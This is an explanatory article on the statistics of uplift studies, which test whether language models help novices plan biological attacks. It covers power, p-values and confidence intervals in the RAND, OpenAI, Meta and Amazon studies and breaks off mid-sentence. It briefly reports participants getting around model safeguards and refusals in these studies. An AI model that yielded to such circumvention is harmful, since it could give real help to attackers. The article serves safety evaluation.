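# Measuring whether language models help novices plan biological attacks: statistical power, significance and small samples

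## How an uplift study works

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves what people can do. In biosecurity, the people are usually novices with little or no training in the relevant biology, and the AI system is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers split the participants into a control arm, which uses only the internet, and a model arm, which also uses a model. Both arms do the same task, often writing a plan for a biological attack that nobody will carry out, and experts score the results. Uplift is the improvement that model access causes over what similar people achieve with the internet and other existing tools.

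An early attempt had no control arm. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a one-hour exercise at MIT in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots answered much of what they asked, and the paper concluded that such models would make dangerous biology accessible to people with little or no laboratory training. But every group had the chatbots and nobody did the same exercise with only a search engine, so there is no way to know how much of the material the students would have found anyway. Soice and colleagues called it a "qualitative classroom exercise". In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a comparison of teams with and without a model, and OpenAI's *Building an early warning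 system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) did the same for individuals. By 2026 the largest studies had several hundred participants.

Developers have tied decisions about releasing models to this question. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and a similar commitment from Anthropic about models that "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. Both phrases imply a comparison with what the person could have done without the model, which a study cannot make if every participant uses a chatbot.

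### From recruitment to scored plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a study that a team at Amazon ran on a model before its release. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plans, with much the same steps for each.

For biology, Gupta and colleagues defined a novice as someone who had completed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics but had not finished a biology degree. They reasoned that people with less training could not act on a model's guidance. They excluded people with more training because those people could already do much of the work unaided, and argued that including them would inflate the measured effect. That last argument is hard to follow for a randomised study, where trained people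 land in both arms and raise both averages. They also give a better reason for the upper limit, which is that safety frameworks focus mostly on whether a model newly enables people who could not have managed alone.

Other studies define "novice" differently. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) accepted people who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, sought people with minimal laboratory experience, yet half of its participants came from biological fields. Results for novices in one study therefore may not apply to novices in another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, notes that researchers cannot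 recruit terrorists, so they must assume which of a terrorist's characteristics are important and look for participants who share them. It warns that employees of AI companies, though convenient to recruit, may have more technical sophistication than many real attackers.

Most people invited to an uplift study don't end up taking part. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and filled in a survey about their citizenship, age, military affiliation, coursework and previous use of language models. Staff then vetted every registrant by hand. This left 527 usable participants, 139 of them in biology. Vetting is needed partly because a trained microbiologist among the novices would distort the result, and partly for security, because the exercise asks people to think about planning attacks.

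The researchers then randomly assign participants to arms. If participants chose for themselves, those already good with chatbots would tend to pick the model, and a higher score in the model arm might reflect their skill rather than the model's help. With random assignment, the arms differ only by chance in any trait, measured or not, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. In groups of ten they may still be large, so the Amazon team also tried to give each group a similar mix of previous experience with language models. The unit of analysis is whatever the researchers randomise, whether a person or a whole team, and it counts as one independent observation however many answers it produces.

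The participants then write their plans. In the Amazon study, everyone in a domain received the same scenario and filled in a structured form stage by stage during a six-hour session. They had a facilitator on hand and a sample plan showing the expected level of detail. The time limit is a compromise, because a real attacker could take weeks or months. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to allow for this and not to mark a plan down just for being in note form. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants answered biology questions and did coding tasks instead of writing attack plans, and had up to 13 hours for the longest of these.

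One of the Amazon groups worked without the model on the first day, then returned on a second day to revise its plans with the model for four hours. Gupta and colleagues call the improvement "revisionist uplift". Their other measure, "generative uplift", compares plans written with the model from the start against plans written without it. Revisionist uplift deserves more caution because no group came back to revise without the model, so any gain on the second day could reflect the four extra hours of work as well as the model's help.

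Finally, experts score the plans without knowing which arm each came from. This blinding guards against a grader who expects the model to help and so gives its users higher scores. In the Amazon study, two technical and two operational experts rated each plan on measures such as the accuracy of each stage, scored on an eleven-point scale. More experts joined when two scores differed too much. The team averaged the four to six ratings of each plan into one data point. Facilitators also deleted giveaways such as "the LLM told me". Complete blinding is still hard to achieve. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers from the model arm were about 38 words longer and contained step-by-step lists far more often, and an expert who reads dozens of plans may well learn to recognise the style.

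### Why the control arm gets the internet

An uplift study needs a control arm with internet access, because someone who gets a correct answer to a dangerous question from a model might have found the same thing with a search engine. OpenAI included such an arm because earlier testing had shown that models could produce information relevant to biological threats, but not that they made it more accessible than the internet already did. Much of that testing was red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end once the harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. A control arm with no tools at all would be nearly as uninformative as no control arm, because information already available on sites like Wikipedia would be counted as uplift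 from the model.

A second gap lies between the model's answer and the novice's plan, because a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to pick out the right reply from several plausible ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave their questions to the models alone, the models often scored higher than the novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25, although on one broad exam the assisted novices outscored the best model. Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to include a model-only condition, since without it nobody can tell whether a good plan came from collaboration or whether the participant passed on the model's text. Where the model alone does much better than novices using it, its test scores overstate what present-day novices get out of it, and a study of those novices may understate what more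 practised users would get.

Keeping models out of the control arm now takes effort. Search engines place AI-written answers above their results, so Zhang and colleagues had control participants use Google's "Web" tab to avoid those answers. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their internet arm still reported occasional use of AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this contamination among the threats to a fair comparison. If the model helps, contamination makes it look less helpful than it is. For example, if one in five control participants secretly used a model and got the full benefit, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth.

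The meaning of "existing tools" is also unclear once most people have a chatbot. Gupta and colleagues, in their comparison of developers' frameworks, note that Meta includes existing AI in the baseline, along with textbooks and the internet. A new model could show no uplift over that baseline even if it and last year's model were both much more useful than the internet alone.

### Difference and ratio

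Suppose that plans in the control arm average 4 out of 10 and plans in the model arm average 5. Researchers can state the uplift as a difference, 1 point, or as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the standard measure and write it as

U = performance with the model / performance without it

which here gives 5/4, or 1.25. A value of 1 means no uplift. They like the ratio because it has no units, so that studies with different scoring systems become comparable, and because a layperson can grasp "five times better" at once.

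The trouble starts when the baseline is low. In every row of this table the model adds exactly one point.

| Control arm average | Model arm average | Difference | Ratio U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 9.0 | 1 point | 1.125 |
| 4.0 | 5.0 | 1 point | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 point | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 point | 6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 point | infinite |

The large ratios are also sensitive to small changes in one person's score. If the ten people in the control arm average 0.2, they earned two points in total, perhaps with one person scoring 2 and the other nine scoring 0. If that one person had scored 1, U would be 12 instead of 6.

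Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that a model lets people do something they could not do at all without it. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a small study can record a baseline of zero by chance. If one novice in five can do a task unaided, a group of ten novices will still all fail about 11% of the time. The claim that ratios are comparable across studies also needs a caveat, because a rubric's zero is usually arbitrary. Relabelling a scale of 1 to 10 as 0 to 9 turns averages of 4 and 5 into 3 and 4, which raises U from 1.25 to 1.33 even though the plans have not changed and the difference is still one point.

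The main result of Zhang and colleagues looks larger or smaller depending on the measure used. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. That is a rise of about 12 percentage points, and the ratio of the two success rates, called the risk ratio, is roughly 3.5. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and when two success rates differ, the ratio of their odds is always further from 1 than the ratio of the rates themselves. The difference between the two ratios is modest when success is rare and large when it is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% is a risk ratio of 1.6 and an odds ratio of 4.

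The difference between the two arms' success rates suits some purposes better than others. A rise from 1% to 4% is only three percentage points, but it means four times as many people can do the task, which may matter more if the task is catastrophic. Reporting both arms' results is safest, because readers can then calculate either measure.

### Two groups of ten

The invented study could instead have ten people in each arm. The control participants score 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and the model participants score 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The averages are still 4 and 5, and the question is whether that difference means the model helped.

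People vary a lot here. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average, is 2 in both arms, and a one-point gap could easily come from a few stronger planners landing in the model arm. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that nothing else happened: the model has no effect, and only the luck of the draw separates the arms. To see what luck can do, write the twenty scores on cards, shuffle them and deal two piles of ten. In roughly three deals out of ten the averages of the piles will differ by a point or more, in one direction or the other. That share is the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. The usual calculation, a t-test, puts it at 0.28. (Researchers who count only differences in the model's favour would halve it, to 0.14.)

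The calculation assumes that the model is useless, so the 28% is not the probability that it is useless.

Researchers fix a cut-off in advance, called the *significance level* or alpha, which is usually 0.05. They call a difference significant when the p-value falls below it. At 0.05, one in twenty studies of a model that gives no help will still find a significant difference, which is a *false alarm*. The opposite error is a *miss*, in which the model does help but the study finds no significant difference. The invented study has a p-value of 0.28, so its result is null and could be a miss.

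Whether the study could plausibly have missed a real effect depends on the *standard error*, which measures how much the difference between the averages would vary if researchers repeated the whole study with new people. For these two groups it is the square root of 2²/10 + 2²/10, or 0.89 points, so the observed gain of 1 point is only slightly larger than the standard error. The 95% *confidence interval*, the range of effects compatible with the data at that level, extends about two standard errors (2.1, for groups this small) on either side of the observed gain, from −0.9 to +2.9. "No significant difference" is a poor summary of this result because the model could be making plans nearly a point worse or nearly three points better, and the data would be compatible with either.

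To compare results across scoring scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation. This gives the *standardised effect*, d, which here is 1/2, or 0.5.

Now suppose that the model truly adds one point. A study's *power* is the probability that it finds a significant difference when there is a true effect of a given size. For a one-point gain, this study's power is about 18%. Its *minimum detectable effect*, the true gain at which power reaches the conventional target of 80%, is about 2.6 points. Low power also means that a significant result will overstate a gain this small. With a standard error of 0.89, an observed gain must reach about 1.9 points to be significant, so any significant estimate of a true one-point gain will be nearly double the true value or more.

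Larger groups reduce the standard error, but slowly. With forty people in each arm, and the same averages and spread, the standard error halves to 0.45 and the p-value drops to about 0.03. The same one-point gain from the same model is now significant. Walsh (2024) made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the RAND and OpenAI studies, whose differences could have been significant with many more participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot too small to give significant results, but suggests that directly observing people as they work with a model has value beyond testing hypotheses. Its team identified several points at which controls might limit malicious use, though these observations do not measure the size of the uplift.

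The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on a judgement about their consequences, and two methodological papers from 2026 lean in opposite directions. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and ask for at least 95% power with alpha at 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets alpha at 0.005 for novel causal claims, to guard against findings that do not hold up. A large enough study could satisfy both standards. In the invented study, with ten people in each arm, the stricter alpha would cut the chance of detecting a true one-point gain from 18% to about 4%.

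## Small teams and the RAND study

The RAND study of January 2024 had 45 participants, more than twice as many as the hypothetical study with ten people in each arm. But they worked in teams of three, and the main comparison was between four teams and eight, so the study had even less power to detect an effect. It tested models from the summer of 2023, so its findings about what models can do are out of date. Its design is still worth examining because newer studies have the same problems and other researchers still cite the null result.

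### Fifteen teams and eight judges

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 45 researchers to play malicious actors planning a biological attack. Of these, 27 came from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They worked on four scenarios, which differed in attacker, location, target population and resources. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company.

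RAND assigned three teams, which it calls "red cells", to each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, which RAND calls LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. RAND withheld the models' real names because it was interested in the threat from language models generally. It randomly assigned the scenarios and tools to the teams. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, so it could spend up to 240 hours on one plan, whereas the novices in the Amazon study had six hours.

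The red cells were not novices. RAND suggested that each should include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with experience of language models. Three extra teams had different backgrounds, and all of them worked on the third scenario:

- Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One used LLM A and the other LLM B.
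- A "black" cell was highly skilled with language models but had no biological or operational experience. It used LLM B. RAND added it after seeing the red cells struggle to get useful answers.

No crimson or black cell worked with the internet alone.

Four biology specialists scored the plans for biological feasibility, and four security specialists scored them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). RAND labels scores of 1 to 3 "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". The experts first scored the plans alone, then met for two days to discuss them. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained why, followed by the expert who had given the highest. After the discussion everyone scored again, and only these second scores counted. This procedure is a form of the *Delphi method*, a structured way of collecting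 expert judgements.

For its main measure, *viability*, RAND took the geometric mean of the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The geometric mean penalises a lopsided plan, on the reasoning that an attack needs both its biology and its operations to work. A plan with 3 for biology and 3 for operations gets 3.0, while one with 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

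### The scores

These are the viability scores of all twelve red cells:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams with only the internet (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). None of the three differences is statistically significant.

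The small overall gap combines two larger ones in opposite directions. Teams with a model scored 0.75 points lower on biological feasibility (p = 0.37) and 0.31 points higher on operational feasibility (p = 0.41). The best result for either model was on operational feasibility, where LLM A's teams beat the internet-only team in three scenarios and tied in the fourth, for an average gain of 0.88 points (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues think this could be luck, since it was one good result among four, and they found no conclusive sign in the chat logs that the gain came from the model. It could well be luck, but with four teams on each side, a real gain of that size would often produce a similar result.

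Using the geometric mean lowers the scores of some individual plans. In the third scenario, LLM A's team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37 rather than the 2.88 an ordinary average would give. Across the twelve teams, the model teams are 0.22 points behind with either kind of average.

### Why a team counts once

RAND randomised teams, and each team wrote a single plan. The three members shared their sources, ideas and mistakes, so one member's unusual skill in biology or a bad approach chosen in the first week would affect the whole team's result. Treating the members as three observations would count the same plan three times. The unit of analysis is therefore the team, and the main comparison has twelve observations.

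Later accounts of the study give larger sample sizes. A review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), lists 45, the number of people. Gupta and colleagues give 15 cells alongside the p-value of 0.64, which was calculated from only the 12 red cells. The study was fairly small even when counted by people. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants.

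The experts' ratings can inflate the apparent sample in the same way. Fifteen plans with four biology ratings each make 60 ratings. (The true total is 58, because only two biologists rated the black cell's plan.) Four ratings of the same plan tend to resemble each other, since a bad plan gets low marks from everyone, so each further rating of it adds less than a rating of a new plan would. If *k* experts rate each plan and any two ratings of a plan have a correlation of *r*, the ratings carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

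number of ratings / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With four experts and a correlation of 0.4, the 60 ratings are equivalent to 60 / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 60 / 2.2, or about 27, independent ratings. RAND published no correlation, so 0.4 is only an illustration, but Mouton and colleagues do say that the experts agreed on most plans from the start. More agreement lowers the number further, and at a correlation of 0.8 it falls to about 18, hardly more than the number of plans.

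An analyst who treated the 60 ratings as independent would get a standard error about 1.5 times too small (the square root of 2.2). The test's false-positive rate would then be about 19% instead of the intended 5%. RAND did not make this mistake. Its reported t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) is −0.49, which matches the result of Welch's t-test on the twelve team scores. Welch's test allows the two arms to have different spreads, while the ordinary t-test assumes they are equal and gives −0.41.

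Hiring more experts does not make up for having too few teams. At a correlation of 0.4, fifteen plans would provide at most the equivalent of 37.5 independent ratings (15 / 0.4), even if a thousand experts read each one. Thirty plans with four experts each would provide the equivalent of about 55.

### How disagreement between experts hides uplift

Extra experts do help in another way, because their disagreements are noise. If two ratings of a plan correlate at 0.4, then about 40% of the variance in single ratings comes from differences between plans that the experts agree on. The other 60% comes from the experts themselves: one is stricter, another misreads a paragraph, a third cares more about some particular flaw. Averaging four ratings cuts the noise to a quarter, so the share of the variance that reflects the plans rises to

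0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/4) = 0.73

This share is the *reliability* of the scores. Random disagreement does not, on average, change the gap between the arms, but it spreads the scores out, which makes the standardised effect smaller. Suppose that a model improves plans by one standard deviation of their real quality. The standardised effect shrinks to about 0.85 (the square root of 0.73) with four experts per plan, and to about 0.63 with one. To make up for the noise, a study would need about 1.4 times as many teams with four experts per plan, and 2.5 times as many with one, as it would with perfect scoring.

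Averaging cannot remove an error that all the experts share, and a meeting may add one. Experts will agree more after a discussion, partly because they have noticed real flaws and partly because someone was persuasive. In the RAND study, plans' scores fell by an average of more than half a point after adjudication, over twice the gap between the arms. If the fall was the same in both arms, it did not distort the comparison. The Amazon team kept its experts' ratings independent and added experts only after large disagreements, which puts the extra effort into the plans with the noisiest scores.

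### What four teams against eight could detect

With four teams in one arm and eight in the other, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1/4 + 1/8), or 0.61 standard deviations. In a study this small, a true effect must be about 3.1 standard errors for the test to have 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% level. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 3.1 × 0.61, or about 1.9 standard deviations. An effect that large would put the average team with a model ahead of about 97% of internet-only teams. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, the test would detect it about one time in nine.

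The next table gives the same figures for one model alone and for a study ten times the size. It converts them into points using a standard deviation of 0.89, the pooled spread of the twelve published scores.

| Internet-only teams against model teams | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | The same in points | Chance of finding a half-deviation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 (one model) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 9% |
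| 4 against 8 (both models) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 11% |
| 40 against 80 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 73% |

The figures in points are rough, partly because the standard deviation was 0.58 among the internet-only teams and 0.99 among the others. Welch's test, which allows for this difference, brings the 1.7 points down to about 1.4. Four scores also give only an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation.

Mouton and colleagues claim more sensitivity than this. They write that their sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. But a gap of about 1.0 is the observed difference needed for significance. If the true effect had been one point, the observed gap would have fallen short of significance about half the time. The tenfold figure is also too low. With ten times as many teams and the same averages and spreads,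 the p-value for the 0.22-point gap would be about 0.13. The gap would become significant with about 16 times as many teams, and 80% power to detect a true difference of that size would take about 33 times as many.

The study's low statistical power comes partly from its use of teams. If the 36 members of the red cells had worked alone, 12 with the internet and 24 with a model, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 1.0 standard deviation, though plans written by individuals might vary more. RAND had a reason to use teams, since real attackers may work in groups and no single participant was likely to know biology, operations and language models.

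Small trials of individuals continue. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection compared ten participants using a pre-launch version of its Beam model with ten using Kimi K3, another company's model. The result was not significant, and like the invented study of the same size, the trial had 80% power only for effects of at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Because both groups used a model, the trial compared the two models and did not measure uplift over the internet.

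### Recovering the confidence interval

Mouton and colleagues give the difference and its p-value but no confidence interval. A reader can calculate an approximate one from those two numbers if the p-value comes from a two-sided t-test, the teams are independent and the averages meet the test's other assumptions. With twelve teams in two arms, the test has about ten degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of averages estimated from them).

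1. A p-value of 0.64 corresponds to a t-value of about 0.48.
2. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 0.22 / 0.48, or 0.46 points.
3. With ten degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is 1.02 points here.
4. The interval therefore runs from −1.24 to +0.80.

Calculating the interval directly from the twelve scores gives almost the same answer, −1.25 to +0.80. So the data are compatible with the models making plans more than a point worse or 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would raise the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.3. The intervals for the separate models are even wider, from −1.8 to +2.0 for LLM A and from −1.6 to +0.5 for LLM B. Someone has to judge whether a gain of 0.8 points would matter before an equivalence test can rule it out.

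### Eighty-one arrangements

Shuffling the scores, as with the cards for the invented study, checks the result without relying on the t-test's assumptions. Each scenario had exactly one internet-only team, so the scores should be shuffled only within each scenario. If the models had no effect, any of the three plans in a scenario is equally likely to have come from the internet-only team. With three possibilities in each of four scenarios, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 arrangements.

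In 53 of the 81, the gap between the arms is at least as large as the one RAND observed, in either direction. That gives a p-value of 53/81, or 0.65, very close to RAND's 0.64.

The number of possible arrangements also limits what the study could have shown. The smallest p-value this test can produce is 1/81, or 0.012, and only the four most extreme arrangements could fall below 0.05. No result could have met the stricter cut-off of 0.005. The test is even more limited for a single model, because each scenario has only two teams to swap, which gives 16 arrangements. The smallest two-sided p-value is then 2/16, or 0.125. Even if LLM A's teams had written flawless plans in all four scenarios and the internet-only teams had written hopeless ones, this test would not have found a significant difference.

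With so few teams, one unusual team can also change the overall result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario, a quarter of the control arm, spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspect that it underperformed. Without the fourth scenario, the overall deficit of the teams with models grows from 0.22 points to 0.57.

### Was attack planning beyond the models?

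Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. The phrase comes from research on office work. In one study they cite, consultants with a model produced results more than 40% better on tasks within the frontier but were 19% less likely to reach correct answers on tasks outside it. Walsh reports an even broader conclusion from the RAND study's release, that language models do not increase the danger of biological attacks by non-state actors, and objects that RAND had tested only planning.

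The difference between the arms cannot support either claim. The interval reaches +0.80, so the result is consistent with the model helping. Even a precise estimate of zero would only show that teams with a model did no better than teams without one. That can happen when the model is useless, when it is about as good as a search engine, or when it could help but refuses.

Refusals were common. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said in interviews that they went back to the internet. LLM B refused less often, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might even have slowed them down. A null result caused by refusals is evidence about a model's safeguards but much weaker evidence about its capability, since someone who gets past the safeguards, or has a model without any, is using a different system. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge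 that they did not test models without guardrails or models that users had retrained.

They also argue that no team, with or without a model, produced a plan in the "satisfactory" range. This result does not depend on a comparison between arms, and it is decent evidence that small teams using the models of 2023 could not produce a workable plan under these conditions, at least in the opinion of eight experts. But poor scores in every arm are compatible with uplift, because if the task is very hard, a model might give real help and still leave the plan short of workable.

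It is also unclear how much the low scores reflect the difficulty of the task. Mouton and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have limited their performance, or attacks may just be very hard to plan. They acknowledge that the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. If experienced specialists had written a plan under the same limits and the same experts had scored it, the result would have helped separate these explanations by showing whether a high score was possible.

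RAND cites the rarity of biological terrorism in support of the third explanation. A database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years contains 36 that used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. (The share is about 0.02%, although RAND prints it as 0.0001 percent.) This supports the view that such attacks are difficult, but the attackers did not have these language models, so the data describe the baseline to which a model might add.

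The chat logs are the most direct evidence for RAND's conclusion. Mouton and colleagues read them all and found nothing that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. They did find troubling answers, but these mostly repeated public information. This finding deserves more weight than the p-value because it concerns what the models actually provided. However, it rests on the researchers' own judgement of what would have been useful, and a novice may be unable to find information that an expert can find online in minutes. The logs and interviews reasonably support the claim that these particular models, with their refusals, gave these teams little help, but they don't establish the broader claim about capability. Mouton and colleagues themselves write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

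The conclusion also dates quickly, as they point out. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a later paper that RAND published, argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples of what a model can explain are a different kind of evidence from a controlled comparison, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other.

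### The crimson and black cells

Only the crimson cells resembled novices. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest viability of all fifteen teams. (RAND also prints separate scores for the second cell, 3.00 for biology and 1.25 for operations, which would make 1.94. It comes last either way.) Mouton and colleagues read this as a hint that people without knowledge of biology or language models do badly even with a model's help. That may be right, but no crimson cell had only the internet, so the RAND study has no comparison to show how much a model adds for novices, which is what most uplift studies try to measure.

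The black cell scored highest, with 5.24. After examining the logs, Mouton and colleagues credited the team's careful reading of the academic literature and found that its skill at getting around safeguards had not affected its performance. Its score is also not fully comparable with the others, because the team started and finished late, only four experts rated its plan, and the plan never went through the adjudication that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. With the same reduction, it would have scored about 4.7, below the 5.11 of LLM A's team in the second scenario.

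RAND cautions that the make-up of a team probably mattered much more than access to a model. Teams clearly differed widely, since the crimson and black cells all had models and worked on the same scenario, yet their scores ran from 1.25 to 5.24. But this caveat is partly a restatement of the study's problem with statistical power. The more scores vary between teams, the harder it is to detect an effect of model access, and the less a null result means. The data also do not establish how the effects of team make-up and model access compare, because the effect of access is uncertain by about a point in each direction.

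### Meta's teams of two

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar study that Meta ran before releasing the models. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal training and others had some training and practical experience, so some participants were closer to novices than RAND's red cells were. The control teams used the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers loaded in advance. Experts scored each plan at four stages, went through a Delphi process and pooled the results into one score. Meta found no significant uplift. Meta and its experts judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such attacks.

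Comparing untrained pairs with a proper control group fixes one of the RAND study's main gaps, and letting the model use tools makes the test more demanding. But six hours is much shorter than RAND's seven weeks, and a model that mostly saves time might be useful in either setting for different reasons.

Meta also reports a power analysis carried out in advance, which RAND does not. The company used a preliminary study to check that the sample was "sufficient for statistical analysis". This is good practice, since a team that calculates power beforehand at least has to think about what it could miss. But whether a sample is sufficient depends on the size of the effect. RAND's twelve teams are enough to detect an effect of 1.9 standard deviations and nearly useless for detecting one of half a deviation. Meta does not state which effect it planned for, how many teams took part, what difference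 it observed or how wide the confidence interval was. Readers can work out from RAND's scores that its null result is weak, but nobody outside Meta can do the same for the Llama 3 study, which may have been much stronger or no better.

Meta also reports no significant uplift in any subgroup, such as larger models, smaller models, biological scenarios or chemical scenarios. These results add little reassurance, because splitting the teams into two equal halves raises the minimum detectable effect within each half by at least 40%. If the full study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an analysis of either half would have only about a 50% chance, or somewhat less if the study were very small.

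## Many outcomes tested at once

Splitting a study into subgroups, as Meta did, leaves less data for each test. It also adds tests, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction makes real effects harder to detect. A public dispute over that trade-off followed OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4. OpenAI reported no significant uplift, but acknowledged in a footnote that a simpler analysis would have produced a significant result. GPT-4 is long out of date and the findings are now mostly of historical interest, but the dispute still matters because most uplift studies have several tasks and several measures.

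### Five tasks and five measures

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four arms of 25 people. Participants worked alone in supervised five-hour sessions, and only two of the hundred ran out of time.

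The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task involved a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Every participant did all five tasks, in random order. Walsh describes the study as using one scenario, which slightly understates its variety.

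An outside expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which arm it came from. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a language model then checked them. Accuracy meant including the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. The other two measures were the time taken and how difficult the participant rated the task.

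Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved time or made the tasks seem easier, and innovation scores were low in every group.

The larger accuracy gain among experts may not mean that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because the two cohorts used different models. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which could refuse. A keyword search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A check by GPT-4 found a smaller gap, with 28 such responses for students and 17 for experts. Some students spent much time trying to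 get around the safeguards. The 0.63-point difference between the two accuracy gains is also less certain than either gain alone, with a standard error about 1.4 times as large if scores vary equally in both cohorts. The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so they represent novices imperfectly.

OpenAI later changed its design so that the effect of expertise could be separated from the effect of safeguards. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, standard GPT-4o or a version without refusals. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) describes a test on the same five stages with no human participants. Models answered the questions and another model graded the answers. This avoids the expense of a human study, but it does not measure uplift.

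The completeness gains need particular caution because the model arm could score higher without knowing more. OpenAI notes that language models tend to produce long answers full of relevant details, while people using the internet don't always write down everything they find. Longer answers also aren't necessarily better. Zhang and colleagues found that their model arm's longer answers were slightly less clear, by about 0.1 standard deviations. A structured form with the same fields for everyone, like the one in the Amazon study, should make scores depend less on how much people write down.

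### Fifty chances of a false alarm

OpenAI compared the two arms on every measure, for every task and in each cohort. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. Suppose that GPT-4 had no effect on anything and that the tests were independent. Each test would then have a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be

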